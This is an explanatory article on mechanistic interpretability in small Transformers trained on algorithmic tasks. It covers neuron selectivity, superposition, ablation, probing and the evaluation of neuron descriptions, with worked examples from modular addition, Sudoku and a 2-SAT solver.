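# Neuron specialisation and superposition in small Transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

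## What are neurons, features and superposition in a small algorithmic Transformer?

A Transformer is a type of neural network that makes a prediction from a sequence of symbols. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models of that size are very hard to analyse, so researchers also train small Transformers, often with a single layer, on algorithmic tasks. These tasks have an exact rule and a well-defined set of inputs, such as adding two numbers modulo 113, sorting a list, or deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. The aim is to work out how the trained weights produce the answer, and this kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability.

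Much of this research concerns neurons, the hidden units inside a Transformer. Some neurons respond to one recognisable property of the input, but many respond to several properties with no obvious connection. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, so the properties have to share dimensions. Small algorithmic models are useful for studying this because researchers can sometimes check what a neuron does on every possible input.

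### One input, step by step

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer small enough to trace from input to output. Its inputs have the form "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the correct output is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. For example, the correct output for "100 50 =" is 37.

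The model treats this input as three tokens, each an entry in its fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix supplies a learned vector of 128 numbers for each token, and the model adds a second learned vector that marks the token's position. The model's answer will come from the resulting vector for "=", which does not yet contain any information about 100 or 50.

Attention brings information from other positions into the vector at the "=" position. An attention head computes a query vector at "=" and a key vector at every position, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It also computes a value vector at every position, averages the values using those weights, and adds a linear transformation of the average to the vector at "=". This model has four heads that work in parallel, and it adds together their contributions.

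The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its result back, so at any point the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

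After attention comes the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which is where the neurons are. With x for the residual vector above "=", it computes

MLP(x) = W_out ReLU(W_in x + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) for each coordinate.

The matrix W_in has 512 rows, one for each neuron. The dot product of a neuron's row with x, plus the neuron's bias (its entry in b), gives a single number z. If z is positive, the neuron outputs z; otherwise it outputs zero and is silent. This output is the post-ReLU activation. Geometrically, each neuron draws a flat boundary through the 128-dimensional space of possible x, stays silent on one side and responds more strongly the further x lies on the other. W_out then has one column of 128 numbers per neuron, and an active neuron adds its own column, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. (Many implementations add another bias after W_out. It contributes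 the same vector on every input.)

Finally, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the residual vector into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer, and the model's answer is the one with the highest logit. Everything after the ReLU is linear in this model, so W_U and W_out can be multiplied into a single matrix, W_U W_out, with 113 rows and 512 columns. Each entry is an output coefficient, the amount by which one unit of a neuron's activation raises or lowers an answer's logit. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks make little use of the path that bypasses the MLP, so the logit for 37, for example, is closely approximated by a weighted sum of the 512 activations. Explaining a neuron therefore requires describing both the inputs that activate it and the answers whose logits it raises or lowers.

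### Why the single neuron is a natural unit

ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from other directions in the hidden layer. Suppose two neurons receive the weighted inputs 1 and −1. ReLU keeps the 1 and sets the −1 to zero, which gives (1, 0). If we instead rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the axes of the hidden layer generally changes what the network computes.

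By contrast, a single number in a residual stream vector, such as the fifth, has no meaning of its own. Everything that enters or leaves the stream passes through a matrix. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can therefore rotate every vector that goes in and build the opposite rotation into every matrix that takes the stream as input, without changing the model's outputs. (Nanda's team left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the argument a little.) Some direction in the residual stream may well have a meaning, but a researcher has to find it.

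Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture singles out, and reserve the word "neuron" for those axes. They say that a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons and makes it sensible to ask whether they do, but does not guarantee that they will.

Even with ReLU, one can renumber the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights, without changing any logit. The size of an activation is therefore a good measure of a neuron's importance only after multiplying it by the neuron's output weights.

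### Features and superposition

There is no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first counts any function of the input, which seems too broad, because "cat" and "car" look like features whereas "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which rules out any feature people have not thought of. They tentatively adopt the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to affect the model's behaviour as well as predict the presence of a concept. For algorithmic tasks, a looser definition is workable: a feature is a property of the input that the model represents or computes, such as "a is even" or the value of a + b.

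A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. A polysemantic neuron, in the definition that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) adopts, fires for many different unrelated features. Whether a neuron meets this definition depends on which features the observer chooses. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small ReLU network that multiplies two numbers by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 with straight-line pieces and subtracting one from the other. Someone who varies x and y one at a time will find neurons that fire when either is large, and will probably call them polysemantic, which is an easy mistake to make on arithmetic tasks. If the features are taken to be x + y and x − y instead, each of those neurons responds to only one.

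Superposition is a claim about a whole layer. Suppose a layer has m dimensions and represents d features, each with its own direction in the space of activations. The activation vector is then

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where f₁ is the value of the first feature on the current input, w₁ is its direction, and so on. The layer is in superposition if d is larger than m. Elhage and colleagues also give a matrix test: set the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W, and the representation is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse. With more columns than dimensions it never has one.

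Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features in a plane, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the dot products of the activation vector with the three unit vectors are 1, −½ and −½, while the true values are 1, 0 and 0. A ReLU sets the two negative values to 0, which recovers the true values exactly. If all three features are equally active, the vectors cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Superposition is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage's team trained toy models that learned arrangements like this.

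Whether features must overlap depends on which part of the model represents them. Nanda's model has 512 neurons and a residual stream of width 128, a four-to-one ratio that Elhage and colleagues describe as typical of Transformers. Two hundred features could fit without overlapping in the MLP's hidden layer but would have to overlap in the residual stream. The literature also uses "superposition" for both representing existing features and computing new ones, which are different problems. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) distinguishes several mathematical models called superposition and adopts a simple one that requires recovering only which features are active, not their exact values.

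### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in representing more than one of them. The reverse does not follow, and two neurons are enough to see why. Let two features take the value 0 or 1, and let a layer store them as

h₁ = 1 + (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Apart from the constant 1, this is the pair (f₁, f₂) rotated by 45 degrees. The constant is a bias that keeps the first neuron positive, so that ReLU changes nothing.

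| f₁ | f₂ | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Both features affect both neurons. The second neuron fires for either feature, so its activation alone does not show which one is present. The two features still have perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional space, and subtracting the constant and rotating back recovers both values exactly. Shi and colleagues use a similar rotation, without the ReLU, to argue that polysemanticity depends on the coordinate system but the angles between feature directions do not. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of neurons in language models, makes the same point about features in a rotated basis.

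Definitions of superposition differ, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the two neurons compute n₁ = 2f₁ + f₂ and n₂ = f₁ + 2f₂. There are still only two features, and simple arithmetic still recovers both, with f₁ = (2n₁ − n₂)/3. But their directions, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are no longer at right angles. Shi's team use the definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). That definition requires only that the directions overlap and that some decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy. This code meets it but not the older definition, which requires more features than dimensions. The team know this and use a separate measure, the number of recoverable features per dimension, to identify cases that meet the older definition. The older definition is more useful for asking whether a layer has run out of room.

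Training can also produce polysemantic neurons in models with at least as many neurons as features, according to work by Lecomte and others that Shi and colleagues describe. Random initial weights can start several features off on the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there. It is not known how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from such accidents, how much from rotation and how much from having more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Establishing it would require recovering more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions, since neurons with mixed responses can have other causes.

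### What exact tasks offer, and what they lack

Algorithmic tasks are attractive mainly because they make a model's features easier to identify, and therefore to count. Modular addition with 113 numbers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained a Transformer on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. Anyone with the weights can compute a neuron's activation on every pair, which gives a complete record of its behaviour on the task.

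Some algorithmic tasks have unlimited possible inputs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), for example, includes a one-layer model that outputs the most frequent letter in a string. Researchers can only test a sample of the possible strings, but they can easily generate more with known answers.

An exact rule also suggests what to look for inside the model. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer Transformers to give a chosen digit of a number N, from 0 to 999, written in base B, from 2 to 30. The textbook method is to raise B to a power, divide N by it, drop the fraction and take the remainder modulo B. Each step yields a quantity that the network may or may not compute. Their models were right on 99.83% of held-out combinations of number and base. The authors note that this does not prove the models would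 work on numbers outside the trained range, which is true of most work of this kind.

Knowing the rule behind a task doesn't tell us which algorithm a model uses to solve it. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), models with different attention designs can learn different procedures for modular addition, and researchers long treated the ReLU MLP as a black box even on this much-studied task.

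The bigger limitation is that language, unlike these tasks, has no complete list of inputs and no agreed list of features, and some of its features are common while others are extremely rare. A task that needs only a handful of quantities may create little pressure for superposition in a layer of 512 neurons, so its absence in a small model is weak evidence about a language model, which may have far more to represent. Small models do, however, allow precise answers to some questions that are vague elsewhere.

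One question is how narrowly a neuron responds, meaning what share of the possible inputs it fires on and whether those inputs have anything in common. Another is whether a layer's neurons are complete, meaning that weighted sums of their activations, plus a constant, can produce every function the task needs. A third is how both answers change with the widths of the MLP and the residual stream and with the number of layers.

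Narrowness (how few inputs a neuron fires on) is easy to confuse with completeness (whether a set of neurons can together produce any function of the input). In a task with the four inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, neurons that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) fire on three, two and one of the inputs. Two of them are fairly broad, but a weighted sum of all three plus a constant can produce any function of x. If the network instead had one neuron that fires only on 2 and another that fires only on 3, both would be as narrow as possible, but no weighted sum of them could distinguish 0 from 1.

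## How can one tell what a neuron responds to and whether the model uses it?

A neuron can fire on a recognisable set of inputs and still have no effect on the model's answer. An analyst usually starts by recording the neuron's activation on every input, measuring how selective the neuron is, and computing which answers' scores it raises or lowers. The analyst then removes the neuron to see what changes, and checks the description of the neuron on fresh inputs.

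### Tabulating activations

For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues plotted a neuron's activation on every pair of numbers in a single image, which makes a regular pattern easy to see. A smaller example, in which a and b are digits from 0 to 3, has only 16 pairs and fits in a table. It uses three neurons that add the two digits and differ only in their bias.

| a + b | Number of pairs | ReLU(a + b − 5) | ReLU(a + b − 4) | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
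|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The neurons ReLU(a + b − 5), ReLU(a + b − 4) and ReLU(a + b − 1) have the same input weights and respond to the same quantity, a + b. The bias alone sets how narrow each one is, so the first fires on 1 pair, the second on 3 and the third on 13. Someone who saw only the first might call it a detector for the pair (3, 3) rather than a neuron that responds to a + b.

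A complete table also avoids the errors that come from looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), a study of image networks, builds its index from the class labels of the images with the strongest activations. In the example, ReLU(a + b − 4) and ReLU(a + b − 1) have the same top three inputs, (3, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 2), but the first neuron outputs zero for every other pair, while the second is active on ten more.

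Many tasks have too many inputs to list, so an analyst can instead sample inputs and group them by some property. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, did this with an eight-layer Transformer trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. For each neuron in the final MLP and each of the 81 cells, they averaged the neuron's activation separately over boards with one possible digit left for that cell, boards with two left, and so on. They subtracted the highest of the other averages from the one-digit average. Most differences were close to zero, but a cutoff of 3.0 picked out 91 of the layer's 3,456 neurons. Every cell had at least one of these neurons, and ten cells had two.

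Such a search can only find neurons that match the property the analyst had in mind. It also compares averages, which could hide an occasional response to something else, so Kniazev and Fijalkow looked at the neurons' activation distributions as well. (Their model uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that gives small negative outputs where ReLU gives zero. "Silent" is therefore approximate there.)

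### Measuring selectivity

The simplest measure of selectivity is the share of inputs on which a neuron fires. That share depends on what counts as firing and on how often each input occurs, as the three neurons show.

| Measure | ReLU(a + b − 5) | ReLU(a + b − 4) | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 0, all pairs equally common | 6% | 19% | 81% |
| Activation above 1, all pairs equally common | 0% | 6% | 63% |
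| Activation above 0, half of all digits are 3s | 25% | 42% | 92% |
| Index without a threshold, all pairs equally common | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.36 |

How selective a neuron looks depends on the activation threshold and the input distribution, even when the network stays the same. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the share of inputs that count as activating ReLU(a + b − 4) to a third. Making 3 a common digit, while keeping 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, more than doubles that share.

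With a fixed threshold above zero, whether a neuron counts as firing also depends on its scale, which is arbitrary. Multiplying the input weights and bias of ReLU(a + b − 4) by 0.4 and its output weights by 2.5 leaves its effect on the model unchanged, but its positive activations would be 0.4 and 0.8 instead of 1 and 2. With a threshold of 0.5, it would then fire on one pair instead of three. A threshold of zero, or one set at a fraction of the neuron's maximum, avoids this.

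The index in the last row needs no threshold. It comes from *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017), a study of the visual cortex, and for N inputs with activations A₁ to A_N it is

(N − (ΣAᵢ)² / ΣAᵢ²) / (N − 1).

The index is 1 if the neuron responds to a single input and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. It is unaffected by rescaling but depends on which inputs the analyst includes.

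Other measures quantify how well a neuron separates classes of input. *Feature contamination* (2024) follows earlier work by Morcos and others in averaging a neuron's activation within each class. Selectivity is then (μ_max − μ)/(|μ_max| + |μ|), where μ_max is the largest class average and μ is the mean of the class averages, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the classes are the seven possible values of a + b, ReLU(a + b − 4) scores 0.65. If they are "a + b is even" and "a + b is odd", the same neuron scores 0, because its average activation is 0.25 in both. A neuron can therefore score low just because the analyst chose the wrong classes.

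### Computing output coefficients

The output coefficients in W_U W_out show how a neuron affects the answer. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) used them in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* to narrow down which neurons to explain. They trained a two-layer ReLU Transformer on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of two-part conditions. The logits for the model's only two relevant answers, "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable", are almost exact negatives of each other, so one coefficient per neuron is enough. Only 35 of the 512 neurons in the second layer had a coefficient with an absolute value above 0.000001. The team dropped one of these because its coefficient and activations were both low, which left 34 to explain.

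The sign of a coefficient can be surprising. Suppose a network has to output 1 when adding a and b in base 4 produces a carry, which happens when a + b is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. Two neurons can do this exactly:

carry = ReLU(a + b − 3) − ReLU(a + b − 4).

The neuron ReLU(a + b − 4) has an output coefficient of −1 and cancels the growth of the other neuron, which would otherwise output 2 and 3 for the largest sums. Its activations alone suggest that it signals a carry, because it fires only when there is one.

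In the Sudoku model, Kniazev and Fijalkow found from the coefficients that neurons that fire when only one digit is possible for a cell raise the logits of all nine digits for that cell almost equally, rather than favouring the possible one. The average increase is 3.00, and the neurons barely affect other cells. The correct digit was already ahead of the other eight before the final MLP in 98.77% of cases. These neurons therefore help determine which cell the model fills next, while earlier layers have usually determined the digit.

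Coefficients measure only a neuron's direct effect on the logits. For a neuron in the last layer, this is the whole effect (apart from any normalisation after it), but later layers can also use the output of an earlier neuron.

### Removing the neuron

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, usually zero or its mean activation. The analyst then records how much this raises the loss, the error that training minimises.

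We count an output above 0.5 from the carry network as a carry. If ReLU(a + b − 3) is ablated by setting it to zero, the network never predicts a carry and is right on 10 of the 16 pairs. If it is set to its mean, 0.625, the network predicts a carry for every sum up to 4 and none for 5 or 6, so it is right on only 3 pairs. The mean squared error, however, is higher with zero (1.25) than with the mean (0.86). Setting the other neuron, ReLU(a + b − 4), to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.375 but leaves all 16 answers correct, so anyone who recorded only accuracy would conclude that the network does not use this neuron.

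Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the replacement value matters. Ablation deletes information, and the analyst wants to measure the effect of that loss, but the replacement value can also mislead the rest of the model, a problem they call spoofing. They propose using whichever constant gives the lowest loss, since any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that it should complete with the correct one of two names. For the median attention head or MLP block, the increase in loss under their method was 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation and 33.0% of the increase under mean ablation.

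Those figures describe whole heads and blocks, and may not apply to single neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is, in general, an arbitrary value for a model component. It is less arbitrary for a ReLU neuron, because a silent ReLU neuron outputs zero. If the neuron is usually silent, its mean is also likely to be close to zero, so the choice between zero and the mean may matter little. But ReLU(a + b − 1) is silent only when the sum is 0 or 1, so setting it to zero on every input gives the rest of the network the output that normally indicates a very small sum.

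A good ablation experiment also measures outputs that the neuron should not affect. Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 boards on which two cells each had one possible digit left, and fixed the neuron or neurons for one of those cells at their mean. The logit of the correct move in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. General damage to the model would probably have lowered both logits. Where a cell had two such neurons, they ablated both, since a surviving duplicate could hide the effect of removing one.

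An analyst can also replace a neuron's activation with the value that the proposed description predicts. Nanda and colleagues did this for the 433 of their 512 neurons whose activations a simple formula fitted well. The loss rose by 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and accuracy did not change. This result is stronger evidence for the description than a large effect from ablation, which shows that a neuron matters but not that the description is right.

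Percentage changes can mislead when the loss is this small. When the same team removed the path that bypasses the MLP, the loss nearly quadrupled with zero ablation and tripled with mean ablation, but it stayed below one millionth and the model made no additional errors.

### Testing the description on new inputs

If the activation table covers every input, the analyst can check a description against all of them and doesn't need a held-out set. If the table covers only a sample, a description may fit the inputs that suggested it better than it fits others. The analyst must therefore test it on inputs they did not use to develop it, and excluding inputs from the model's training is not enough to ensure this.

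Palumbo and colleagues described neurons with decision trees, among other methods, and judged the whole explanation against four axioms. They generated 200,000 formulas, separate from the model's training data, and kept 40% for testing. Their account of what the first layer extracts from a formula matched the model on every test formula, ignoring the order of the two terms in each condition. Since a larger sample might contain a failure, they reported an upper bound on the error rate of 0.0000374, at 95% confidence, rather than a rate of zero.

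A description also has to beat a trivial one. "This neuron never fires" is right about ReLU(a + b − 5) on 15 of the 16 pairs, or 94%, but misses the one pair that activates the neuron. It is therefore better to measure both what fraction of the activating inputs the description covers and what fraction of the inputs it covers activate the neuron. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found that many widely used scores fail basic checks and stay the same after massive changes to the labels that say where a concept is present.

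*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies both precautions to single weights. A language model proposes a rule for when a weight is active, and the rule may cover at most half the positions in the text. A random rule therefore scores at most 0.5 on average, and the pass mark is 0.75. On text the language model had not seen, scores fell more for ordinary models than for models trained to have few non-zero weights. The paper's explanation is that more of the ordinary models' scores were near chance to begin with, and some had been high by luck.

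### Good scores for untrained networks

Writing descriptions by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model write and score them, which is called automated interpretability. A high score may not mean that the method has found something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by applying the same procedure to networks that had learned nothing.

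They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They scored latents, which are the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, keeping the trained embeddings in some copies. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

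For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of each latent from examples of text that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in passages it was given. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control's scores stayed near chance.

A random network can get a good score because its input already has structure. In the two-digit example, a neuron with random weights on a and b fires on the pairs to one side of a straight line through the grid. A short description of that set would be accurate, although the neuron has learned nothing. Something similar seems to have happened in Pythia. Latents from the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas those from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in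 later layers. Both kinds of latent can be described accurately, and the score does not measure how much computation the model does to produce them.

Other studies have found the same weakness. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2, although retraining the autoencoder from a different random start did not produce the same features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and got an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. The scores can also be noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes one feature whose score on a test of predicted activations ranged from −0.316 to 0.707 over five samples of the same text, although the five descriptions were similar.

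There is evidence on the other side. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares three trained language models with random copies, using a procedure that works on a model's own dimensions without an autoencoder. Of 175 features, 11 reached the pass mark in one random copy and none did in the other two. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap in their smallest models and cite earlier work in which the scores separated trained from random one-layer Transformers, so the problem may be milder in small models. However, none of these experiments scored the ReLU neurons of a model trained on an algorithmic task, so it is sensible to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy, which takes little compute for a model that small.

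### Readable but unused quantities

An analyst can also mistake a quantity that is recoverable from a layer's activations for one that the model uses. The usual tool for recovering such quantities is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict the quantity. Suppose one neuron holds a, another holds b, and the network outputs their sum. A probe can recover a − b perfectly by subtracting one activation from the other, but the network never uses the difference.

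Darade and Thorat found a much less obvious case in the three ten-layer Transformers they trained to extract base-B digits. These models receive a number N, a base B and the position D of the digit to extract, with D = 0 for the ones digit. The textbook method starts by dividing N by B^D. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.94 and the answer is 15.

Probes strongly supported the idea that the models follow this method. At the position of the token for D, a probe recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 (a perfect fit) and the quotient with an R² of 0.96. A linear formula that predicted them directly from N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50, respectively. But there is reason for caution, because probes also did well on the models before training, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards.

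The next experiment tested what the model uses. The positions that produce the answer receive information from the D position through attention, and blocking this route in every layer cut accuracy from almost 100% to 32.06%. This shows that the route matters, but not what information it carries. A further experiment therefore ran the model on a second input, the donor, and replaced only what the answer positions receive from the D position with what they receive from it in the donor run.

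Suppose the donor has N = 100 and the same B and D as before. Its quotient is 6.25 and its answer is 6. If the route carried the quotient, the patched model should tend to change its answer from 15 towards 6. In the experiment, when the donor differed only in N or only in B, all three models still gave the correct answer for the original input 100% of the time. When the donor differed only in D, the models gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carries D, even though the quotient can be read at the position where the route starts.

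A search for the attention routes that the models need supported the same conclusion. A fifth of the candidate connections were enough for 93.40% accuracy, and in these reduced models N, B and D reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes. This rules out one natural version of the textbook method, in which the model works out the quotient at the D position and passes it on, but the model might still perform a division at the answer positions. The experiment tested attention routes, not single neurons, but the same reasoning applies to a neuron whose activation tracks an intermediate step of a calculation. To show that the model uses that step, the analyst has to change the activation to the value it would have for a different input and check that the answer changes to match.

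## Do single neurons respond to narrow sets of inputs? The case of 2-SAT

Some ReLU neurons respond to narrow sets of inputs, and the most thoroughly described examples come from a Transformer that solves 2-SAT. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) traced how this model reaches its answer and described each neuron that contributes to it. Palumbo and colleagues also applied their validation method to a modular-addition model in a revised version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

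### The problem and the model

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins two literals with "or", and a literal is either a variable or its negation. The clause (x₁ or not x₂), for example, is true unless x₁ is false and x₂ is true. An assignment sets every variable to true or false, and a formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes all its clauses true.

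The formulas in this study have ten clauses and up to five variables. Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 assignments, which can be written as strings such as TFTFF (x₁ and x₃ true, the others false). A clause on two different variables rules out one combination of their values, and therefore 8 of the 32 assignments. The formula is unsatisfiable if its clauses together rule out all 32.

There are too many formulas to tabulate a neuron's activation on each. Even if we count only sets of ten different clauses, each on two different variables, there are about 848 million. But the 32 assignments are easy to list, and they turn out to be useful for describing the neurons.

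The model has two layers, a residual width of 128, and 512 ReLU neurons in the second-layer MLP, which is the relevant one here. Its accuracy on test formulas is 99.76%.

Fast algorithms for 2-SAT treat a clause such as (x₁ or x₂) as the rule "if x₁ is false, x₂ must be true" and look for chains of such rules that end in a contradiction. The Transformer instead learned a method much closer to brute force that tests many assignments in parallel. This is practical with five variables, but 20 variables have more than a million possible assignments.

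### From clauses to an answer

The first block (the first layer's attention and MLP) gathers each clause at the position of its second literal. This is the earliest position where both literals are available in a model whose positions can attend only to themselves and earlier positions.

The model needs this step because a list of literals does not determine the answer. The four clauses (x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂) together rule out every assignment. The same eight literals can form (x₁ or x₂) twice and (not x₁ or not x₂) twice, and then x₁ = true, x₂ = false is a solution. The two formulas differ only in how the literals are paired.

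The second block combines the clauses and tests the formula. The analysis of output coefficients showed that only 34 of its 512 neurons matter. All 34 raise the logit for "satisfiable" and lower the one for "unsatisfiable". None of them detects a contradiction, so the model answers "unsatisfiable" by default when these neurons are inactive or nearly so.

Each of the 34 neurons fires for formulas that particular assignments satisfy. It is easy to see why a ReLU neuron is suited to this. An assignment satisfies a formula if it violates none of the clauses, and the number of violated clauses is a sum with one term per clause. Attention can deliver such a sum (or an average, which differs only in scale). If k is the number of clauses that an assignment violates, the neuron

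ReLU(1 − k)

outputs 1 when k is 0 and is silent when k is 1 or more. The bias supplies the 1, and the ReLU discards the difference between failing by one clause and failing by several.

Palumbo and colleagues report that each neuron's contribution is large enough to decide the answer alone, though they qualify this in an appendix. Some qualification is unavoidable, because the size of the contribution depends on the neuron's activation, which varies. Suppose the model favours "unsatisfiable" by 5 units and every coefficient is 1. A single neuron with an activation of 6 is enough to change the answer to "satisfiable", but one with an activation of 3 is not, unless another neuron also contributes. A formula with several solutions will often activate several neurons, and their contributions add up.

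### A small formula worked through

The simplest version of this scheme has one ReLU(1 − k) neuron for each assignment. It is an idealisation of the trained model, but it makes the logic easy to follow. Consider three clauses on three variables:

(x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or x₃), (not x₂ or not x₃).

The table shows each neuron's output for this formula and for two longer formulas, made by adding first (not x₁ or x₂) and then (x₁ or x₃).

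| Assignment | Clauses violated, of the first three | Output, three clauses | Output with (not x₁ or x₂) added | Output with (x₁ or x₃) also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TTF | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TFF | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTF | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FFT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FFF | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three clauses, the neurons for TFT and FTF fire, and the answer is "satisfiable". Adding the fourth clause silences the TFT neuron, but the FTF neuron still fires and the answer stays the same. Adding the fifth clause silences the FTF neuron too, and the answer changes to "unsatisfiable". In a five-variable version, each row would stand for four assignments, since x₄ and x₅ could each be true or false.

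We can estimate how selective such a neuron is. If each of the ten clauses picks two different variables at random and negates each with probability ½, a given assignment satisfies each clause with probability ¾, and all ten with probability (¾)¹⁰, or 5.6%. A neuron that fires whenever any of four similar assignments works, such as those that begin TFT, would fire on about 17% of formulas. These neurons are selective, but each would still fire fairly often on a long list of random formulas.

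### Why it is not one neuron per assignment

The trained neurons typically respond to several assignments each, and these sets overlap, so one assignment can activate several neurons. The model therefore does not dedicate one neuron to each assignment, although it has enough neurons to do so (34 for 32 assignments). Some assignments also lower a neuron's activation on the formulas they satisfy.

The layer could easily use a separate neuron for each assignment, because the other 478 neurons contribute almost nothing to the answer. These mixed responses are therefore not a sign that it has too few neurons. The neurons are also not necessarily polysemantic. One that fires for TFTTT, TFTTF, TFTFT and TFTFF may be responding to a single feature, namely that the formula has a solution beginning TFT.

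It is natural to describe such a neuron with "or": it fires if assignment A, B or C satisfies the formula. However, a single ReLU neuron has trouble computing this exactly. Suppose its weighted input is a plain sum over the clauses, plus a bias, and it fires on both of these formulas:

- (x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), which only x₁ = true, x₂ = true satisfies;
- (x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or not x₂), which only x₁ = true, x₂ = false satisfies.

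A formula with the same first two clauses, followed by one copy of (not x₁ or x₂) and one of (not x₁ or not x₂), is unsatisfiable. But the neuron's weighted input for this formula is exactly halfway between its weighted inputs for the other two formulas, which are both positive. The neuron therefore fires on this formula too, and if its effect on the output is large enough, the model gives the wrong answer.

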